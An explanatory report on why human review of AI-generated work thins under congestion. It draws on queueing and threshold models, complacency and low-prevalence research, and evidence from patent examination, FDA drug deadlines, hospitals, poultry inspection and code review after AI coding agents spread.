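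The same reasoning explains why a better AI system may not reduce missed errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a similar rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. In one example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed defect takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a worker who checks optimally lets through defects in 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI system is. Cutting the share of defective drafts from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many defects get through. Fewer get through only when the AI system's defect rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking.

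In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, θ depends on the team's utilisation, ρ. Other things being equal, θ is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)², so going from 80% to 90% utilisation halves the team's spare time and quadruples θ, as in the step from 1 to 4 in the table. Utilisation also depends on how long checks take, because shorter checks free up reviewer time but cause more rework. They solve for the value of θ at which these effects balance.

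They do this for an ordinary mix of drafts and a riskier one. The riskier mix raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.329, although utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%. Their parameters imply that about 40% of drafts in the ordinary mix contain an error, compared with 69% in the riskier one. Yet the average check shortens from about 32 minutes to 21, and the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from about 9% to 32%. Shallower checks cause most of the harm. The share of drafts that get no check falls from about 25% to 10%, because few drafts in the riskier mix look safe enough to skip.

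These numbers are extreme. Few organisations would knowingly deploy an AI system that was wrong in 40% of cases, and the authors assume that a missed error does as much harm as making one task wait four hours. But the calculation shows that reviewers can check less just when the drafts get worse, if bad drafts and long queues occur together. The authors suggest that this often happens, for example at the end of a financial quarter.

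### When skipping a check is efficient

If K includes everyone's losses from a missed error, and θ is the true loss from delay, then skipping drafts below the threshold is efficient. Suppose K is 50, θ is 4 and κ is 2. For a draft with a 3% risk of error, a 15-minute check causes a delay loss of 1.00 and reduces the expected loss from error by only 0.59. If the queue consists of patients waiting for prescriptions, checking that draft would do more harm than good.

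An organisation may bear only part of the loss, though. Suppose a missed error costs the organisation 10 and costs its customers another 40. An organisation that counts only its own loss skips everything below 4/(2 × 10), or 20% risk. Counting the whole loss, the threshold should be 4/(2 × 50), or 4%. Drafts with a risk between 4% and 20% therefore go out unchecked when they should not. For a draft with a 10% risk, the best check would last about 27 minutes:

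| | No check | 27-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 0 | 1.83 |
| Expected loss to the organisation | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss to customers | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Total | 5.00 | 3.83 |

The check reduces the total cost by 1.17. But if the organisation bears all of the delay, the check raises the organisation's own cost from 1.00 to 2.23, so the organisation skips it. The same conflict between total cost and the organisation's own cost exists when the queue is short, but it does less damage. At θ = 1, the organisation's threshold is 5% and the right one is 1%, so the range of wrongly skipped drafts is 4 percentage points wide. Congestion widens it to 16.

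Even the 4% threshold is right only for the reviewers the organisation already has. θ may be high because the organisation hired too few reviewers or sends them too much work. An organisation that bears only a fifth of the loss has too little reason to hire more reviewers or send them less work.

An organisation and its reviewers can also have different incentives to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. The worker and the institution gain and lose different amounts when the task succeeds or fails, so even a perfectly rational worker who knows how reliable the AI system is can check too little for the institution's purposes. The institution can then end up worse off than it was without AI. In the model, a small difference in checking ability can also determine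 whether workers do the task themselves or delegate it.

If a reviewer is fully answerable for the queue but personally loses only 2 from a missed error, the threshold formula gives 4/(2 × 2), or 100%, and the reviewer would approve everything unread. This is an extreme case, because reviewers usually care about more than their own losses, but it shows how holding people accountable for delays and not for errors can produce review in name only.

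There is some experimental support for the idea that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research which found that making checking easier and making the consequences of error more salient both made people more engaged. These changes correspond roughly to a higher κ and a higher K. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected less, possibly because they underestimated the risk.

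### What the model takes for granted

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their parameters for illustration and did not fit them to workplace data. Their results therefore show what could happen, and in which direction, but the thresholds are not estimates for any real team.

They also treat all the reviewers as one server. In real organisations, junior staff often handle routine cases and pass difficult ones to senior colleagues. AI could leave the juniors with less to do while the seniors fall behind, and an average across the team would hide this.

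A more serious assumption is that reviewers read the risk signals correctly. In Lijo's example with five-minute searches, a worker who thinks the AI system errs a tenth as often as it does can appear to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once missed defects are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Lijo then tested an AI reviewer that checked business briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test shows how much the threshold rule depends on good information, though not how people would behave.

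According to Lijo, an organisation needs to check 352 drafts and find no defects to be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 0.85%. The three reviewers in the running example would need about four days to check that many if they did nothing else.

A team with a backlog also struggles to notice when its risk estimates are wrong. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms that use machine learning to choose which posts people review. The algorithm learns only from the posts that people review, and a backlog delays that learning. Similarly, a team that stops checking drafts it estimates to be below 20% risk stops finding out whether those estimates are right.

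A fixed threshold can also be exploited where someone wants errors to get through, as in fraud or security review. An attacker who learns the threshold can stay just below it and avoid review. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some of the checks random.

### Complacency

Psychologists have long had a different explanation for weak checking, which is that people who supervise reliable automation stop paying close attention without deciding that the risk is worth taking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not cure it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong.

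A long queue could also cause complacency if reviewers are handling several tasks at once. An observer would then find it hard to tell whether a reviewer had sensibly raised the threshold for checking a draft or had stopped paying attention. A reviewer applying a threshold skips the safest drafts and knows that some risk remains, while an inattentive reviewer may miss errors in risky drafts and feel sure there are none.

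Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people were often confident in their solutions when they had missed a defect. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automated tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the other 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they found it.

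A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

This experiment had no queue and did not vary time pressure. In separate interviews, however, some of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues spoke to said they checked less when in a hurry or when little was at stake. One described it as a deliberate choice and "more of a discipline problem", while another said that when very busy they might not notice they were doing it. Checking less is probably deliberate in some cases and unnoticed in others, sometimes for the same person.

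Experiments on time pressure give mixed results. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI system. AI advice still improved their accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies have found conflicting results on whether people under time pressure depend on automation more or less.

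### Rare errors

People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

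*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target. This resembles a raised threshold, except that it comes from what people expect to see rather than from a queue. Neither short time limits nor professional experience reliably changed the effect. The average effect was large, but smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average.

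Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

If the effect carries over from images to text and code, which these experiments did not test, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve, however long the queue is. The number of missed errors could still fall, because there would be fewer to miss. At the rates Wolfe's participants showed, reviewers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images if 500 contained one, and 3 if 10 did. But human review would add less and less, and a manager who assumed that it still caught 93% of errors would be too optimistic.

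The explanations also point to different remedies. If reviewers check less because time spent on one item delays the rest of the queue, they should check more once the queue shortens. A shorter queue might not help if they check less because they are complacent or because errors are rare. Field evidence from before AI on hurried reviewers is relevant to choosing between these explanations, as is the finding that code reviewers did not check less when AI agents began sending them more work.

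To help people catch rare errors, researchers have tried making targets seem more common. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. But feedback on every answer during an ordinary search made the problem worse, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A review team could similarly mix known faults into its work. If the three reviewers together checked nine planted outputs a day at 12 minutes each, this would take 108 minutes, or a tenth of their capacity, and the queue would grow faster.

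## What happened when human review limited output before AI?

Long before AI, reviewers had more to check than they had time for. Patent examiners, drug reviewers and meat inspectors check things that other people are waiting to use or sell, and hospital staff care for patients while others wait for beds. In some of these settings, the time available for each case changed for reasons unrelated to the case. These natural experiments let researchers measure how having less time affects people's work without asking them how careful they are.

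### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, largely by searching for earlier patents and publications that describe something similar (prior art). The US Patent and Trademark Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the time by about 10 to 15%. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner has 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex, the time falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 over the same grades.

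Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to find out what happens when examiners have less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out grounds for rejection has to grant it. Examiners who run short of time should therefore make more mistakes in the applicant's favour, and the results fit that expectation:

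| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Same change, holding years of service constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of grounds for rejection | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | 44% | – | −7.0 points |

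Obviousness takes the longest to establish, because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. The examiner's share of the cited prior art is a rough measure of how hard the examiner searched, since applicants supply the rest.

The last row measures validity against the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. The 7-point drop is an average over all the patents an examiner granted, most of which would have passed at either grade. Suppose the grant rate rises from 60% to 70%. One patent in seven is then an extra one, and the extra patents must do 49 points worse than the others to lower the average by 7. A small fall in average quality can therefore mean many bad decisions among the extra patents, though this estimate is rough because the foreign comparison covers only inventions whose owners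 applied in all three places.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as those at the junior GS-7 grade. Giving examiners that much time would require many more of them.

Promoted examiners also have more experience, higher pay and less supervision, any of which could make them more lenient. To separate the effect of experience from that of promotion, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person's earlier record. They could do this because examiners are promoted at different times and many stay at one grade for years. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while examiners stayed at the new grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than five points below where it had started. Experience itself therefore seems to make examiners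 stricter, perhaps because they get better at building a case for rejection. Higher pay is also an unlikely explanation, because examiners get raises within a grade without losing review time, and their grant rates do not keep climbing.

Promoted examiners did not receive easier applications either. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, and the share from large companies stayed almost flat from GS-11 upwards.

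Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. At the last two promotions, examiners gain authority to sign off on some or all of their own decisions. However, 6.6 of the 10.3 points come before either of those promotions. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have relaxed informally at the earlier promotions. But they argue that obviousness rejections fell the most, as they would if examiners were short of time, and that supervisors would have had to relax suddenly at each promotion and then gradually tighten up again to produce the same pattern. A shortage of time is the more likely explanation, though reduced supervision may have contributed.

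There is also some doubt about how bad the extra patents were. A foreign refusal does not prove that a US patent is invalid, and the result depends partly on how quality is measured. In a 2014 draft, Frakes and Wasserman found that owners were much less likely to renew patents granted by GS-14 examiners, but that later patents cited these about as often as patents granted by GS-7 examiners.

Examiners' hours depend on their pay grade, not the length of the queue, so the study can't show that a backlog makes managers cut checking time. It does show that examiners with less time do less of the slowest work and approve more of what they should probably have rejected.

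### Hospital staff under load

In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied two groups at a US teaching hospital, the heart and chest surgery unit and the porters who move patients between departments. The study is evidence about hurried work in general, since neither group was reviewing other people's output, but it is still useful because it separates short busy spells from long ones.

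The porters made about 17,000 trips, which took 13 minutes on average. When load rose by 20%, they finished a trip about 3% faster. Porters can't skip part of a trip, so they were moving faster, although the hospital kept no record of errors such as taking a patient to the wrong place. But after four hours in which the share of busy porters was ten percentage points above normal, the next trip took about 0.9% longer.

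A surgical unit can free a bed either by treating patients faster or by sending them home sooner. In one study of 2,740 patients, who stayed 13 days on average, a 10% rise in occupied beds was associated with stays about 20% shorter. The effect grew stronger as the unit filled up. A separate calculation in the same study compared each patient's stay with the stay predicted from their medical condition and found a reduction of only 0.7 days, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

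Sustained overwork lengthened stays instead. After a week with occupancy one percentage point above usual, the next patients stayed about 2% longer, or six hours. By these estimates, a week with 10% more patients than usual would cancel nearly all of the speed-up.

Overwork was also associated with more deaths. About 6.8% of patients died in hospital, and a ten-point rise in the overwork measure added about 2.2 percentage points to that rate, though the true increase could be anywhere from about half a point to four points. A high load during a patient's stay had no detectable effect on deaths in hospital. Patients who went home early were somewhat more likely to die in the following month, but so few died after discharge that this amounted to less than one extra death per 1,000 patients.

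The data come from a single hospital, and patients admitted after a busy week may have differed in ways that the researchers' controls for age, illness and type of operation did not capture. If the pattern carries over to review, a team could probably work through one busy week with little loss of quality. A team that receives 120 outputs a day and can properly check 90, however, is overloaded every week. The same evidence weakens the case for longer shifts, which add scheduled reviewing hours but may slow people down and lead to more mistakes.

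### Drug reviewers with more staff and a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies would pay fees to fund FDA staff, and in return the FDA would decide within set times. It promised to decide on 90% of applications within six months for a priority drug, such as one for a disease with no satisfactory treatment, and within twelve months for any other. After 1997, the twelve-month limit became ten.

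The fees paid for more review capacity. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the fees. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This is the clearest example of the value of a reviewer-hour, because a company with a drug waiting for approval loses sales every month and so has good reason to pay for its review.

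The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Approvals did not cluster this way before the fees. Approvals of ordinary drugs had a similar peak at the twelve-month deadline and a weaker one at ten months.

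Drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, and the standard error implies that the true figure could be between about 1.5 and 32.

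In the threshold model, an hour of review becomes much harder to spare as the deadline approaches and easy to spare again once it has passed, because a late drug no longer counts towards the 90% target. Carpenter and colleagues add that a missed deadline is certain and easy to see, and could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, while the harm from a poor decision emerges slowly and may never be traced. They suspect that the rush affected the end of the review, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff described the same problem in a 2003 government survey, and drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

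The FDA disputed an earlier version of this research, which Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs in the comparison group were unusual.

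Carpenter then corrected the data and admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction narrowed the gap but did not close it. It also left a disagreement about what counts as near a deadline, because 88 of 314 drugs is 28%, far from a vast majority.

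A more basic problem is that drugs weren't assigned to the deadline at random. A drug approved early may have been an easy case, and one approved late may have had extra scrutiny because someone had concerns about it. The 2012 study controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and got similar results after matching comparable drugs, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that such methods can't remove every hidden difference.

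Evidence from outside the fee system is similar. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (NBER, 2020) reports that about 20% of approvals come in December, compared with 8% if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to regulators rushing to meet their own informal targets, so abolishing the legal deadlines might not have stopped the rush.

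None of this shows that the fees and deadlines did more harm than good. Patients also suffer while a useful drug waits for approval, and Carpenter and colleagues say the net effect may have been positive. They also note that the FDA began to apply the review deadlines less strictly in 2008.

Speed still attracts more public attention than quality. In April 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that the FDA had just approved two new cancer drugs in 45 and 55 days, and that the fastest approval before then had taken 310 days. *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (FactCheck.org, 2026) points out that neither drug was completely new. One approval was for a wider use of an existing drug and the other for a new combination.

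### Meat inspectors and faster lines

US law requires a government inspector to examine every chicken carcass at a slaughter plant. Under one of the older inspection systems, an inspector could examine at most 35 birds a minute, so a plant that wanted a faster line needed the government to supply more inspectors. In 2014, the US Department of Agriculture gave plants the option of a New Poultry Inspection System, in which the plant's own employees first sort the carcasses and remove defective ones. A single government inspector then examines the rest, at up to 140 a minute. At these maximum speeds, the inspector has 0.4 seconds for each bird, down from 1.7. Other inspectors move to tasks away from the line, such as checking the plant's records and taking samples.

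This could improve safety, because the bacteria that make people ill are invisible and an inspector may do more good by testing for them than by looking at birds. But people whose employer profits from a faster line then do the first sort, and the government inspector has less time to notice what they missed.

The evidence on outcomes is much weaker than for patents or drugs. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not thoroughly evaluated the pilot projects behind the change. Much of the later dispute has been about injuries to plant workers. A 2019 rule introduced a similar system for pigs and removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour, but in 2021 a federal court struck that part down because the department had not properly considered worker safety. In March 2025 the department nevertheless announced plans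 to allow faster lines in pork and poultry plants.

### Why the responses differed

In each case, something was hard to change, and the pressure fell on whatever was easier to adjust:

| Setting | What was hard to change | What gave way | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | The schedule of hours per application | Searching and the slowest kind of rejection | More patents that foreign offices refused |
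| Surgery | The number of beds | Length of stay | More deaths after long overwork, few from early discharge |
| New drugs | The deadline | Probably expert advice and work on labels | More warnings and withdrawals, though the cause is disputed |
| Poultry | A government inspector for every bird | Who sorts the birds, and the time for each | Unclear |

Drug review seems to have gained staff because the companies that were waiting could pay for reviewers, and Congress gave them a way to do it. The poultry plants were waiting too, but they had their own employees take over part of the work instead of funding more government inspectors. This was possible because the department could treat sorting as separate from the inspection that the law reserved for the government. Patent examiners had a schedule of hours that had barely changed since 1976, so their time per application wasn't based on an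 estimate of how long a good search would take. The patent office did add two hours per application in 2010, which shows that a review body can also increase review time.

The FDA's expansion counts against the prediction, drawn from the bottleneck literature, that organisations add reviewers where training is quick, because drug review takes scarce scientific expertise. Having someone to pay for the reviewers seems to have mattered more than how quickly they could be trained. Patent examination does show why training is expensive. A junior examiner (GS-7) gets almost twice as many hours as a senior one (GS-14) for the same application, and a senior colleague still has to approve the junior examiner's decision.

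Patent examiners cut back most on checking for obviousness, even though they raised that objection in 72% of applications, more often than any other kind. They seem to have cut back on the checks that took longest rather than those that seldom found anything. That is worrying for AI review, where the errors that take longest to find may also be the ones that automated tests miss.

In the hospital data, the surgical unit shortened stays more sharply as it filled up, which offers some support for the prediction that pressure grows with the gap between work and capacity. But the staff were responding to a full ward, and none of the four cases measures how managers react as a queue for review gets longer or provides evidence on whether money for automation goes to the review step.

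The evidence better supports the prediction that problems move downstream, at least for drugs and patents. Doctors and patients discovered the side effects that the FDA had missed, and a company facing a doubtful patent has to pay for a licence or fight it in court. Neither problem appears in the reviewing agency's figures for finished work. An agency judged on those figures would have seen shorter reviews and more decisions per examiner, and could reasonably have concluded that its reviews were working better than before.

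## What happened to code review when AI agents began writing the code?

Since 2025, AI agents have been writing code faster than engineers can read it. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely recalls that directors began talking around January 2026 about the bottleneck moving from coding to review. Software is a good place to test that claim because companies' tools record when someone submits, comments on and approves each change.

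### Pull requests and who approves them

A developer who wants to change a company's software works on a separate copy of the code and saves progress in small steps called commits. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept the change. A reviewer compares the old and new lines and can comment, approve or ask for revisions. If the developer makes revisions, the reviewer looks again. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code, and the company later releases it to users.

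Each company decides who may approve a pull request. Some accept any colleague other than the author, while others require someone responsible for that part of the code. If the software enforces the rule, a pull request is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the change can't be merged until someone approves it. But a reviewer can approve with one click, without leaving a comment.

Reviewers look for more than bugs. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the engineer David Poll, who sees review as a way to decide whether a change should be part of the product at all. Fowler sees it mainly as a way to keep the code healthy. A reviewer might reject working code because it duplicates something the company already has, and a count of bugs found would not include that decision.

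### How Chen and Stratton measured the effect

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). The paper uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms monitor their engineering teams. The data combine code records from GitHub, tasks from the project tracker Jira, calendars, staff records and logs of AI use. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026.

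It looks separately at AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat, and AI agents, which carry out longer tasks partly on their own. For each, it compares firms that adopted the technology at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its code output rises by 40% over the next few months, while output at a similar firm that has not yet adopted them rises by 10%. The paper would attribute the 30-percentage-point difference to the agents.

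This works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, though a firm with ambitious plans might rush these steps. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including developers who rarely use the tools, so the effect on a heavy user is probably larger.

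### More code, but little more finished work

In the August version, assistants had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into use, and resolved "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. These counts would be misleading if teams had taken on bigger tasks, so they also trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. They found no significant change in employment either.

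They attribute the gap between code and finished work to review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

A hypothetical firm used to submit 100 pull requests a week, and reviewers asked for changes on 13 of them. With agents, it submits 123, and reviewers ask for changes on about 31. Requests for changes have more than doubled, while the number of pull requests that go through without one has risen by only 6%, from 87 to about 92. Most of a 23% increase in pull requests can therefore end up as extra rounds of review, though the 6% is not an estimate of growth in finished work, because developers can fix and resubmit the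 pull requests that need changes.

Reviewers asked for more changes even though the average pull request did not get bigger, and Pipeline Mag infers that the drafts had become worse. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can affect both the amount of code and its quality, and the remedy depends on which is causing the delay. Extra reviewers help when there are more good drafts to review. If the drafts are bad, those reviewers would spend much of their time sending work back, and better AI or more checking by the code's author would help more.

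Stricter standards could also explain the figures. A junior engineer interviewed for the paper said their company began requiring senior approval for AI-written code after such code caused outages. If other firms did the same, reviewers might have rejected drafts they would once have accepted.

### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a blog post about the revision, it covers 655 firms and 445 million work events, and the data now run to August 2026. The effects of adopting agents in the two versions are as follows:

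| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| People or labour in review | Share of workers who review +14% | Review labour +43% |
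| Bug reports per developer | – | No significant change |

The new estimate for finished work, 13.7%, is just above the August version's upper bound of 12%. The five extra months include newer agents, which may have written better code, but the set of firms also changed, so the difference does not show that agents improved.

Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took about 58% longer. The second figure probably includes time when nobody was reading, such as while the author made revisions, because review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. The number of pull requests rose by 36% and total review labour by 43%, while labour spent writing code fell by 23%.

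This shift in labour may have kept the queues from growing uncontrollably. Suppose reviewers had been busy 80% of the time before agents arrived. With 36% more pull requests and no extra labour, reviews would have required 109% of their available time, and the queue would have grown every week. If each check takes as long as before, the waiting-time formula links a 60% longer wait to reviewers being busy only about 86% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide because reviewers also write code and attend meetings, but it suggests that these firms added almost as much review time as the extra work required.

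More code, longer waits for review and little extra output are what one would expect if review were the bottleneck. But unclear specifications or slow releases could also hold back finished work. Chen and Stratton did not run the strict test, which is to add hours of review, change nothing else, and see whether more work gets finished.

### Did reviewers relax?

According to the bottleneck account, pressure on review grows with the gap between output and review capacity, and checking less is one way to relieve it. On these measures, the firms instead checked more. Reviewers asked for changes more often and wrote more comments, and firms put more labour into review. Woodruff had written two days before that most teams rubber-stamp the flood of AI code, but withdrew the claim after reading the revision.

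However, reviews can become more demanding even as the review threshold rises. In the earlier example from Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a 21-minute check cut a draft's risk of error from 10% to 5%. If drafts become twice as risky and the cost of delay rises by half, the check lengthens to 29 minutes, but the remaining risk rises to 7.5%. Reviewers would then let more errors through despite spending longer on each draft.

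With 36% more pull requests, that change would double the number of errors that get past review. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and the estimate was slightly negative. This is evidence against a large rise in the threshold, if bug reports are a reasonable measure of errors.

They may not be. As Woodruff points out, a bug report in Jira is very different from an outage, and the paper has no data on incidents. Some faults in the newest code will take months to appear. Companies that pay for engineering analytics are also probably more disciplined than most, so reviewers elsewhere may have been less careful.

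The rise in comments is also ambiguous, because AI review tools write some of them. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms had used such tools by March 2026, and that the tools wrote 23% of review comments, although they appeared on only 11% of pull requests. If the 35% rise includes AI comments, and there were hardly any of those before, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request. Requests for changes nearly doubled, which is better evidence that reviewers became more demanding.

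The spread of AI review tools fits the prediction that money for automation goes to the review step. But these firms mostly used the tools alongside human reviewers, who still did most of the reviewing. Platform Engineering (2026) quotes Nicholas Arcolano of Jellyfish as saying that no company in Jellyfish's data lets agents send code straight to users.

### A company where human review thinned

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

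It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to AI, estimating that its use raised a developer's output by about 46% after allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

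The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, this works out roughly as follows:

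| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the company handled the rest through quick approvals and automation. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since good code may need no comment, but reviewers probably didn't read twice as much code with the same care.

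Some of the company's figures nevertheless resembled Chen and Stratton's. The average review time on developers' work rose by about 12% when they adopted AI. After the target was announced, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other work by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more comments from people. Nearly a third of pull requests were getting no human review, but a manager who looked only at review times and comments could have concluded that review was becoming more thorough.

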